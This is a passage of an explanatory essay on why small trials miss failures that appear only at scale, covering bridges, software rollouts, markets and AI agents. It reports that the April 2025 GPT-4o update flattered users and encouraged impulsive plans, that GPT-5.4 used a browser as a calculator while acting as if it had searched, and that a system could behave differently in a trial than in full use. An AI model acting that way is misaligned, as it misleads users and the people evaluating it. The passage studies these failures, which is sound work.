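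Measuring the probability p also takes many samples when p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times. To reduce the sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change by giving those answers less weight. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

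With these estimates, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the highest risk among queries they had set aside. This was a fairly easy test, because the set-aside group was only a little over twice as large as the first. Both groups also came from a random split of 25 rewordings of each question, so most questions would have appeared in both. In the same experiment, harmless-looking changes of wording altered the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a reason for caution.

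OpenAI has tried to make its test queries more like real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then counted each kind of misbehaviour and used the rate as a forecast. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, but they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by half or more. The largest error, 21-fold, was for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, which the model did 35 times per 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, and little to changes in what users asked.

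Counting failures directly is likely to miss the rarest ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism, and instead searches for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, then estimates how common such prompts are. All of these methods examine one model's replies, so they could miss failures caused by interactions among thousands of copies that share a market or a server.

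### Small price changes in a market

When people interact through a price, a small experiment can measure how a whole market would respond to a slight change. An ordinary small trial cannot, because it leaves the price where it was. Suppose a childcare voucher would lead each family to buy two more hours a week at today's price. If every family received one, the extra demand would raise the price and some families would cut back. With d for the extra hours at today's price, a for the hours per family that nurseries add when the price rises by a dollar, and b for the hours that each family gives up, the price rises by d/(a + b) and the final gain is

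d a / (a + b)

If a and b are both 1, the price rises by one dollar and each family ends up with one extra hour instead of two.

An experimenter can measure a and b without raising the price for everyone. Some families and nurseries, chosen at random, get a price slightly above the market's, and others get one slightly below it. The changes cancel out, so the market price hardly moves, but the difference between the groups shows how strongly people respond. Evan Munro, Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu developed this approach in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, which combines a randomised treatment with randomised prices. *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, an earlier paper by Wager and Xu, applied a similar idea to platforms such as ride-hailing services. The platform varies drivers' pay slightly and uses a model of how drivers share the available customers to work out the effect of changing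 everybody's pay. It then moves pay a small step in the better direction and measures again.

Repeating the measurement matters because the slope near today's price may not hold at other prices. If the nurseries have a few empty places, they can take more children at first, so a is 1 in a small experiment. Once they are full, a drops to zero until somebody builds another nursery, and vouchers for every family would mostly raise the price. The Kenyan businesses in the cash-transfer study also had idle capacity, which a much larger transfer might have used up.

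The method also works only if people affect one another mainly through a price that the experimenter can vary. French job seekers competed for vacancies, which have no price, so researchers had to coach different shares of job seekers in many separate towns. Graduate wages are a price, but they take years to respond to a tuition subsidy.

### What extrapolation requires

The tester has to know which quantity to track. At Tacoma Narrows, observers spent months recording the deck's vertical waves, but extrapolating from those readings could not have predicted the wind speed at which the deck twisted. For that, they would have had to track the damping of the twisting motion. A tester makes the same mistake by counting the machines wrongly marked as dead in a small Cassandra cluster rather than timing the calculation.

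The quantity must also be large enough to measure at the scale of the test. In the example of 100 job seekers and 50 jobs, coaching one person lowers everyone else's chance of getting a job by half a percentage point. By the usual rules of trial design, a test would need about 160,000 people in towns with coaching, and as many in towns without it, to detect such a small loss. Coaching ten people in every hundred lowers the others' chance by 4.5 points, so about 2,000 people in each group would be enough, though the test would need more if the towns differ for other reasons.

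Finally, the quantity has to keep changing with scale in the same way all the way to full size. If a single Californian district had tried smaller classes before the rest of the state, it could have accurately measured the right quantity, the share of new teachers without a full certificate. But it could probably also have hired certified teachers from neighbouring districts, so the share would have stayed low however many classes it added. When every district began hiring at once, the neighbouring districts no longer had teachers to spare.

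## Creating full-scale conditions in part of a deployment

If every school in a large, isolated region of California had cut its class sizes before the rest of the state, the shortage of teachers might have appeared there first. Testers of bridges and computers can similarly put the full load on one part of a system, or on all of it for a short time.

Suppose a company wants to try a new service on 10,000 of its million possible users, who live in 100 towns of equal size. It can choose 1% of the people in every town or everybody in one town. The first plan gives 495,000 pairs of users who live in the same town, while the second gives about 50 million. Each town's roads and shops would have to serve 100 users under the first plan, but the chosen town's would have to serve 10,000 under the second.

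Spreading is better for finding individual faults. It reaches more kinds of people and equipment, and every town has plenty of non-users for comparison. A single town may be unusual. If ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between towns, n people in one town give about as precise an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

people drawn at random from everywhere. With ρ at just 1%, 10,000 people in one town are worth about 99. This is one reason the French trial of job coaching used 235 labour markets.

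Concentrating a load in one part of a system is better for finding interactions than spreading it evenly. The north span of the Millennium Bridge had a threshold of about 165 people. A group of 200 would have exceeded it if they had all stood on that span, but spreading them evenly over the three spans would have put only about 49 there.

The test site also has to be isolated enough that the interaction being tested happens within it. If k towns place equal demand on a shared resource and one of them multiplies its demand by m, total demand rises by only (m − 1)/k. For example, when one of ten towns triples its use of a shared power station, the station's load rises by only 20%, so the test is weak evidence of what would happen if all ten did the same.

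### Canary releases

Software companies often spread out the first users of a new version through canary releases, which keep most traffic on the old version as a control. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, write that the navigation company Waze estimated canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents.

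In an example from Google, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, the whole service fails only 1% of requests, so few users are affected. On a graph of the whole service, that 1% might be mistaken for normal variation. Engineers therefore plot the two versions separately so that the 20% failure rate is easy to see.

This comparison works badly when the fault is in something both versions share. Suppose a new version answers users as before but sends two extra database queries in the background, for a total of three per request instead of one. Before the rollout, the database runs at half its capacity. If a share x of traffic moves to the new version, the load becomes 0.5(1 + 2x), as a fraction of capacity. The table uses the simplest queueing model, in which a query that takes 10 milliseconds on an idle database takes an average of 10/(1 − load) milliseconds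 under load.

| Traffic on the new version | Database load | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20 ms |
| 1% | 51% | 20.4 ms |
| 5% | 55% | 22 ms |
| 25% | 75% | 40 ms |
| 40% | 90% | 100 ms |
| 50% | 100% | grows without limit |

At 1%, the delay is too small to notice. Queries from both versions wait in the same queue, so the delay is the same for both, and a comparison would show no difference even at 40%. Google recommends checking metrics against fixed limits as well as comparing the versions. It also warns that a canary released at a quiet time of day is unlikely to reveal faults that need a heavy load. In this example, a team would find the problem at 1% if it thought to count database queries per request.

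### Moving live traffic onto one cluster

*Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a system Facebook used to measure how much load a group of machines could carry. The system shifts real users' requests to chosen data centres until those centres approach their limits. These requests reach all the caches and databases that a simulation might leave out. By 2016, Facebook had been using the system for three years and had 1.7 billion users.

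The Morning Paper's *Kraken* (2016) describes how Kraken tests a cluster by raising the fraction of requests the cluster receives from the load balancer, the software that divides requests among clusters. The first increases are about 15%. Kraken checks the cluster's health every five minutes because a shift takes about two minutes to show its effect. As the health readings near their limits, the increases shrink to 1%.

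The two main readings are the rate of fatal errors and the response time that 99% of requests stay within. Facebook later added others, such as the delay in web servers' queues. The test stops when any reading reaches its fixed limit, which should happen before users notice much.

In one test, response times exceeded their limit when the cluster was at 75% of its capacity, short of the 93% target. As load rose, requests spent longer waiting for the cache. Other tests found poorly balanced loads, exhausted resources and new software that ran slower than the old. Early tests stopped at about 70% of theoretical capacity, but after repeated testing and fixes they routinely exceeded 90%.

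Later practice includes load-testing both individual services and whole regions. @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*, the summary of a Facebook talk, reports 80,000 live tests a day on individual services. Facebook also loads whole regions, because a service that passes alone can still fail when loaded together with others. In *TrafficShift*, Michael Kehoe of LinkedIn explains that artificial load on single services did not give its engineers enough confidence either, so they began moving live traffic between data centres.

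Moving traffic doesn't increase the total, so a company that expects its busiest day ever has to simulate the extra customers. Shopify (2025), whose software runs online shops, describes five tests of its whole platform between April and October, before the Black Friday sales. Scripts imitated shoppers who browsed, filled carts and paid, on the machines that served real customers. The fourth test reached 146 million requests and more than 80,000 checkouts a minute. The tests were so large that Shopify ran all but the last at night and coordinated them with YouTube. To save money, Shopify has brought some components up to full size only on test days.

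In the first two tests, core operations produced errors and checkout queues backed up. The fourth test set off an unplanned failover, which automatically moved traffic away from a region, and the engineers found delays in bringing regions back. Partway through the programme, the engineers added logged-in shoppers, who were a small part of the traffic but ran into limits that anonymous visitors never met. A test with the right number of users can therefore still miss failures if it leaves out some kinds of user.

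### Imitating hundreds of machines on one

Developers who can't afford a large cluster can emulate one by running the real program in an imitation of its surroundings. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) ran up to 512 nodes on one 16-core computer.

Starting 512 separate copies of the program would not have worked. With Cassandra, the database whose machines wrongly marked each other as dead, this approach worked only up to about 50 copies. Beyond that, messages went out too late even though the processors were not fully busy. Running all the nodes inside one program, with shared queues and a shared pool of workers, raised the limit to about 130 nodes. At that point the processors became the limit, because every node was doing the same heavy calculation.

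Emulating a cluster on an overcrowded computer causes failures of its own. In one test of 256 nodes, a real cluster wrongly marked machines as dead about 2,000 times, while the emulated cluster did so 21,000 times.

ScaleCheck solves this by replacing the calculation with a wait. In a first, slower run, it records the input, output and duration of each heavy calculation. In later runs, a node that reaches the calculation sleeps for the recorded time, then uses the recorded output. A sleeping node uses almost no processor time, so hundreds can sleep at once. Its messages are still as late as they would be if the node had its own machine, and this delay causes the failure. With the waits in place, the number of false alarms came close to the real cluster's. For this bug, the first run took two hours and each repeat took 15 minutes.

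To find out which calculations matter, the tool adds nodes one at a time, up to about 30, and records which lists in memory grow. It then searches the code for loops over those lists. It found 131 in Cassandra and 92 in the file system HDFS. Thirty nodes are too few to cause the failures but enough to show which loops will take longer in a bigger cluster.

ScaleCheck reproduced ten known bugs in four storage systems and exposed four new ones. One of the new bugs was in Cassandra and appeared only with 512 nodes, when removing a single node caused almost 100,000 false alarms. The other three were in HDFS, where a loop could lock the central machine that keeps track of the files. One of them made that machine unresponsive for more than 40 seconds. It had recently affected a customer, and HDFS's developers had been looking for it for four weeks.

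The method covers the number of machines and the processing time they need, but not heavy request loads or large amounts of data. Of the 444 faults Zhu and colleagues collected, only 98 depended on the number of machines. Somebody also has to write each test by hand, and the researchers had written tests covering 44% of the loops in Cassandra and 69% of those in HDFS. The repeated runs also keep messages in their recorded order, so they could miss a fault that needs a different order.

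### Two thousand people on the repaired bridge

The engineers could test the whole of the repaired Millennium Bridge because it was still closed. Taylor reports that in the first test, in January 2002 after workers had fitted the dampers, 700 people crossed in groups of various sizes at set speeds, with at most one person per square metre, and nothing unusual happened. If spread evenly, about 170 of them would have been on the north span, which might have been enough to set the old bridge swaying. At the end of the month, a storm with gusts of around 120 km/h also caused no trouble.

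The main test began at six in the evening on 30 January with 2,000 people, mostly workers from nearby offices. They waited in fenced areas at each end, then crossed as one crowd that filled the deck at about 1.5 people per square metre, as on the opening day. Pacers with reflective flags walked among them to keep the speed steady. Police and safety officials were spread through the crowd, and rescue boats waited just downstream.

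The crowd crossed three times, each at a different speed, which was sensible because the bridge had swayed at several frequencies. For the fourth crossing, the organisers announced that more refreshments were available off the bridge, first come, first served, and let people walk as they liked. The peak acceleration was 0.006 g, about one fortieth of the peak on the opening day.

This is much better evidence than a calculation that the dampers should work, since the test used the real bridge and the load that had made it fail. But the crowd was thinner than the two people per square metre that Arup had designed for. The test also lasted only one evening, so it could not show how the dampers would age. They have to last 50 years, which means more than a billion movements.

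### What defeats these tests

A test that isolates one part of a system depends on the rest being there, so it cannot reproduce effects that exist only for the whole system. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's quarterly "storm tests", which cut one data centre off completely to check that the others can take over its work. In 2021 Facebook lost all its data centres at once when a command meant to measure spare capacity on its global network took down every connection between them, as Communications of the ACM recounts. No healthy data centre was left to take over, and engineers could not get into the buildings to repair the fault.

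Effects can also spread between regions, and the conditions for a failure may never arise during the test. Both happened to Google in 2025. On 29 May it added new checks to Service Control, a program that determines whether requests to its cloud services are within their limits. According to Google's incident report, reproduced by the ticketing company Ventrata, the code went out region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout. When someone made one on 12 June, Google's systems copied the policy data to every region almost instantly, and the fault took effect around the world.

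Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the rollout to laying land mines across the regions. Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the data that triggered it. In the passages of the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google also admits that the new code had no proper error handling and no switch for turning it on gradually. With such a switch, Google could have tried the policy change in one region while keeping the new checks off in the others.

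Short tests can miss effects that develop slowly. A team that releases software 20 times a day and follows Google's advice to test one canary at a time can run each canary for at most 72 minutes, so it would miss a fault that takes three days to fill a machine's memory. The tuition subsidy is harder to test because a statewide trial would have to run for years before graduate wages changed, and graduates might move away in the meantime.

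Finally, the test itself can do harm. Facebook's first attempts to empty a data centre of traffic took more than ten hours, with many interruptions, and caused failures in other services. Google points out that load testing a billing system with artificial customers could charge real credit cards.

Kraken's stopping rules reduce the risk, but they depend on the cluster recovering once the extra traffic has gone, which doesn't happen in a metastable failure such as a retry storm. One extra second of reduced processing power was enough to cause a lasting failure in the MongoDB database, and a check every five minutes would be far too slow to catch that. Raising traffic in small steps helps to avoid the danger, but it also makes the test easier than a real emergency because caches have time to fill. A cluster that reaches 93% of its capacity this way may fail at a lower load if the traffic arrives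 all at once.

### When nobody can run the test

Engineers can keep the load below the level they have tested. For the new Cassandra bug, the developers advised users to add or remove nodes one at a time, waiting two minutes between them. This prevents the false alarms, but changing 100 nodes then takes over three hours, which is too slow for a company whose traffic has just doubled.

A second option is to keep spare capacity. Facebook plans for its network switches to run at 75% of their capacity, so it must buy a third more capacity than its expected traffic needs. But after one network failure, a storage system tried to catch up by copying data at more than ten times its normal rate, which used up the spare bandwidth and delayed other services. Facebook then set a limit for each service.

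Some systems shed load automatically. When Facebook's servers are overloaded, some of them switch step by step to simpler methods of ranking what users see, until the load is manageable. Users still get an answer, but probably a less relevant one. Facebook's engineers prefer this to switching automatically to backup systems, because they found that automatic switching made faults harder to trace.

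The remaining precaution is to keep a way of returning to the state before the change. Facebook releases changes one location at a time, partly because it can quickly send a location's traffic elsewhere. In one incident, a new setting crashed every copy of a search program in one data centre. Engineers noticed within 2 minutes and moved the traffic away in another 7, while finding the cause took 20. Users therefore had about 9 minutes of trouble instead of at least 22. This requires enough spare capacity in the other data centres to take the traffic. Google describes a more expensive arrangement, called blue/green deployment, which keeps a complete second copy of the system ready and so needs twice the machines.

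Rolling back a change stops further damage but doesn't undo damage already done, such as a payment taken twice. It can also be slow. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that in Google's outage of June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had an off switch ready after about 25. They had deployed it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered fairly quickly, but one of the largest took about two hours and 40 minutes.

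## AI systems acting across a whole economy

An AI system can come to act across a whole economy without anyone planning it. This happens when one model, or many copies of a few models, advises on or carries out a large share of the purchases, hiring, trading or planning in a market. Each customer decides separately to use the system, and none controls how much of the market relies on it.

Some economic uses of AI are already common. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites surveys in which 62% of UK companies use AI for hiring. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that AI agents were trading through more than 150,000 accounts at the broker Robinhood by September 2026. Neither figure measures the share of decisions that AI makes. For example, a company can use AI for hiring and still have a recruiter choose every candidate.

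The number of people using a model doesn't show how much of a market they make up. Two petrol stations can be the entire market in a small town, while ten million people who use a model to draft letters may have no effect on one another.

### The argument and its premises

The case for caution rests on three premises:

1. The result of using an AI system depends on the share of the market that uses it.
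2. A trial covers a small share.
3. Nobody knows how the result changes between that share and the full one.

If all three premises are true, a successful trial does not guarantee that the full plan will work. The argument is valid, so how much weight it deserves depends on how often the premises are true.

The first premise is false for much AI use. A translated letter is no worse because a million other people are having letters translated. More uses do produce more harmful errors, but these are exposure failures, which testers can forecast at least roughly from smaller samples. The premise holds when users compete or draw on something they share. Suppose a shopping assistant sends every customer to the cheapest shop for a kettle, and the shop has 500 in stock. This works in a trial with 100 customers, but with 10,000 customers, 9,500 will find none left unless the shop raises its price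 first.

The second premise is usually true, but developers can sometimes get around it by concentrating a rollout in one town. They can also simulate a market in which every trader is an AI. However, a system that can tell a trial from full use may behave differently in the two, which makes the trial weaker evidence, whatever share of the activity AI systems handle in it.

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because a relation that nobody has measured may still be measurable. Economists varied the share of job seekers who received coaching to find out how coaching displaces other job seekers. Researchers have similarly begun to vary the share of AI agents in simulated markets.

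Even when all three premises hold, they justify only looking for evidence at higher levels of adoption. They don't show that full adoption will fail, and it could turn out better than the trial. The same argument applies to any large change, so it can't be a reason to forbid AI in particular.

### Petrol stations that both use pricing software

The clearest evidence from a real market predates today's AI agents. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing pattern had changed abruptly. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

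Stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because local competition is already changing, and that change would also affect margins. The researchers therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

In the 2020 working-paper version by Assad and the same colleagues, the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

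If the software simply set better prices, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The rise therefore seems to come from how competing stations respond to each other.

A trial spread thinly over the country would have missed most of the rise in margins. If a share s of stations adopts at random, the chance that both stations in a two-station market adopt is s², so the average rise in margins across such markets is 28% × s². At a share of 10% that is 0.28%, which a researcher would struggle to detect. A linear extrapolation would predict 2.8% at full adoption, a tenth of the true figure. A trial in which both stations in a two-station town adopted would test the effect of full adoption in that market.

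The reason margins rose is less certain. Each program may have learned that undercutting the other is unprofitable. Or both stations may have bought from the same supplier, whose software then coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) compare such adopters to the spokes of a wheel in a shorter article with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers also had to infer which stations had adopted the software and when, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figure of 28%.

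### Models that make the same mistakes

The petrol stations affected each other through their prices. AI systems can also fail together without any contact, because they are similar. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of the average error of N agents:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. As agents are added, the second term shrinks because independent errors cancel, but the first term stays the same.

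To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 invented trading situations. They removed the part of each response that corrected a wrong price and compared what was left. One model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 never cancels. The table shows what these two figures imply.

| Agents | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
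|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |

An error shared by AI agents would be hard to see in a small market trial. If the agents place a fraction s of all orders, a shared error e shifts the average order by s × e. When s is 1%, the shift is a hundredth of what it would be at full adoption. However, a tester can find the correlation without a market by giving several models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

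*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published results from existing tests to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise simply because some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so better models should choose them more often.

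Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike, and that whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Their evidence is weaker than 21 comparisons would normally provide, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models. Still, the two studies agree, and together they suggest that buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to.

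### Ten employers with the same opinion

In hiring, correlated errors could lead every employer to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview and the other 75% would get none.

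These figures overstate the harm, because an applicant can take only one job. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, and 30 people were hired whichever models the employers used. The people hired got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the newest models from different companies. Those models were more alike than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

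Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten companies to find out where the agreement comes from. They tested each model in its raw version and in its finished version after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and the model chose one to interview. They changed the name and graduation year of one candidate to suggest a different race, sex or age, and ran 121,600 such choices per model.

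All ten raw models rejected 5.6% of the candidates. All ten finished models rejected 17.3%. Ten coin tosses would reject about 0.1%.

That rise is partly good news. Ten judges who always picked the better of two candidates would unanimously reject half of the candidates. The finished models were better at matching skills and experience to the job, and Bone and colleagues think this explains most of the models' agreement.

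The bias against older applicants is harder to defend. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to pick an older applicant, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. The rate of unanimous rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. An employer who tested one model could have found this bias, but not that other companies' models shared it. Applicants could not have known either, since each rejection arrives separately. The models had only 14 to 35 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest models.

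### Agents that influence one another

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, a group can develop a preference that its members did not start with. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this with a game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds and does not know it belongs to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter, as did groups of 200.

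Given only the letters Q and M to choose from, one of the models picked M 50.8% of the time in its first round, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third round it picked M about 56% of the time, and its groups settled on M more often than on Q. Agents that always insisted on the other letter could overturn a settled choice, but the number required varied widely. For one model, 2% of the group was enough in one direction, while another model required 67%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these thresholds are out of date, but it is still useful to know that the researchers could not have guessed them from an agent's first answer.

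However, a test of a single agent could have revealed the bias if the agent had been given a history of earlier rounds. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often, but this one did so in only 45%. The original test missed the bias because the agent had no memory, not because there was only one agent.

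In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop for up to 100 customers among 300 businesses, also run by AI agents. The shopping agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a slower one. In a market full of such agents, businesses would gain more by investing in quick replies than in good food or low prices.

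That race for speed would appear only with wide use, but the habit behind it showed up in a test with one customer and three identical businesses. Bansal and colleagues also report that performance fell sharply "with scale," by which they mean the number of search results each agent saw, not the number of agents. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with one model and 65% with another. A developer could measure this drop with a single agent and a long list of results.

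Two 2026 papers study whole markets of newer AI agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reports experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. Human traders in such auctions usually approach the price at which supply equals demand, but markets of AI agents did so less reliably. *Machine Spirits* covers 15 models and finds that markets with a mixture of them can swing widely without any outside shock. Agents that were good at making a profit sometimes made these swings worse, so a developer who tested only for profit would have approved those agents.

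METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large groups of agents outside the laboratory had behaved in ways their operators had not planned.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets used automated traders long before AI agents. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Wang and Saxena put the temporary loss at nearly a trillion dollars.

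In findings published that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The selling program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

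A simplified model shows how that could get out of hand. Suppose unrelated trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands k times in all. If the program's sales settle at S contracts a minute, then

S = 0.09 (B + kS), or S = 0.09 B / (1 − 0.09k)

The program sells about 10% of B if k is 1 and 32% if k is 8. If k is above about 11, sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts or somebody stops it. On the day, the futures exchange's systems paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

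CME, the company that runs the exchange, disputed this account, arguing that the program's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he never meant to execute, and said these had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year. The 2010 report had not mentioned these orders, and how much they mattered is still in dispute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) used the exchange's records to show that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, behaviour that was harmless on an ordinary day helped to spread the crash.

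The mutual fund company had sold a similar number of contracts earlier in the year without trouble. That sale took more than five hours and used programs that took account of price and time, so its success was evidence about a different design. A trial of the new program on a calm day would probably have gone well too, but a reviewer could have noticed that nothing in the program's rules would stop it from selling at a terrible price.

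### AI traders in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues tested how a market changes as AI agents replace other traders. Their simulated market had one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They varied the proportion of AI traders from 0% to 100%, and the rest bought and sold at random.

When the AI traders had accurate information, the gap between price and true value shrank steadily as their share rose. The first premise of the argument is true in this case, but a small trial would have understated the benefit.

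The researchers then gave every AI trader the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. This time the gap grew with the share of AI traders, and when all the traders were AI, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Two of the three models traded in the right direction only 54% and 68% of the time, and the third did worse than chance, at 42%.

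A trial at full share would have led to the wrong conclusion if the news had been accurate that day. Because the harm rose with the share, a trial at 20% with misleading news would have been more informative.

The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. The commentary told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the apparent shared error of judgement may be agents following that instruction. The market also had no participants who might have noticed a bargain and bought. Each condition had only three to five runs.

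Wang and Saxena found a similar result with newer models. They showed three models a fake headline and the hoax press release that, in 2000, cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three sold everything they held. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Without any hoax, a crash of 9.2%, about the size of the one in 2010, grew to 17.3% when 400 agents sold as prices fell.

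None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large shares. Automatic halts and strict loss limits did prevent the crashes, provided they worked without consulting the model. Here too, an experimenter could see the cause in a single agent, which sold its whole position because of one unconfirmed headline. The experimenter needed many agents only to see how much damage such selling would do.

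The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that wide use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing move together. Wang and Saxena cite a public warning by the Bank of England in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI agents that trade alike. According to a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 72% of US banks lack a way to switch off an AI model in an emergency, a procedure for reporting its failures, or both. The warnings rest largely on simulations and on comparisons with earlier crashes.

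### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is harder to classify. OpenAI finished releasing it to all users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI responded by changing the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day.

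OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new version of a model. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users liked it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of everything else, and it decided to trust the standard tests and the A/B test over the testers' impressions.

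*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model validated people and prolonged conversations too readily, and set up a channel to discuss the problem. Anthropic, a competitor, had had a test for sycophancy since 2022.

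The flattery itself was visible in single conversations to people who looked for it, so it was not a scale-dependent failure. The A/B test also detected it, but scored it as a success. A test a hundred times larger would only have measured more precisely how much users liked being flattered.

Part of the harm did depend on the number of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. That estimate came after the release of GPT-5, a newer and safer model, and does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it gives an idea of how rare the most vulnerable users are. A test with 1,000 people would have about an even chance of including none of them. This is an exposure failure, and a tester could have dealt with it by studying vulnerable users directly.

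A different kind of interaction, between changes to the model, may also have contributed. OpenAI had made several changes, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. Each looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This interaction happened inside one model and could have been found before anyone used it.

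Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI had received worrying emails about strange conversations that same month.

### Where the positions differ

In response to the episode, OpenAI promises better tests before release, but says that they "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find the rest. This is the argument for iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive versions, watches what happens and corrects them. The strength of this approach is that people find uses and faults that no tester would think of.

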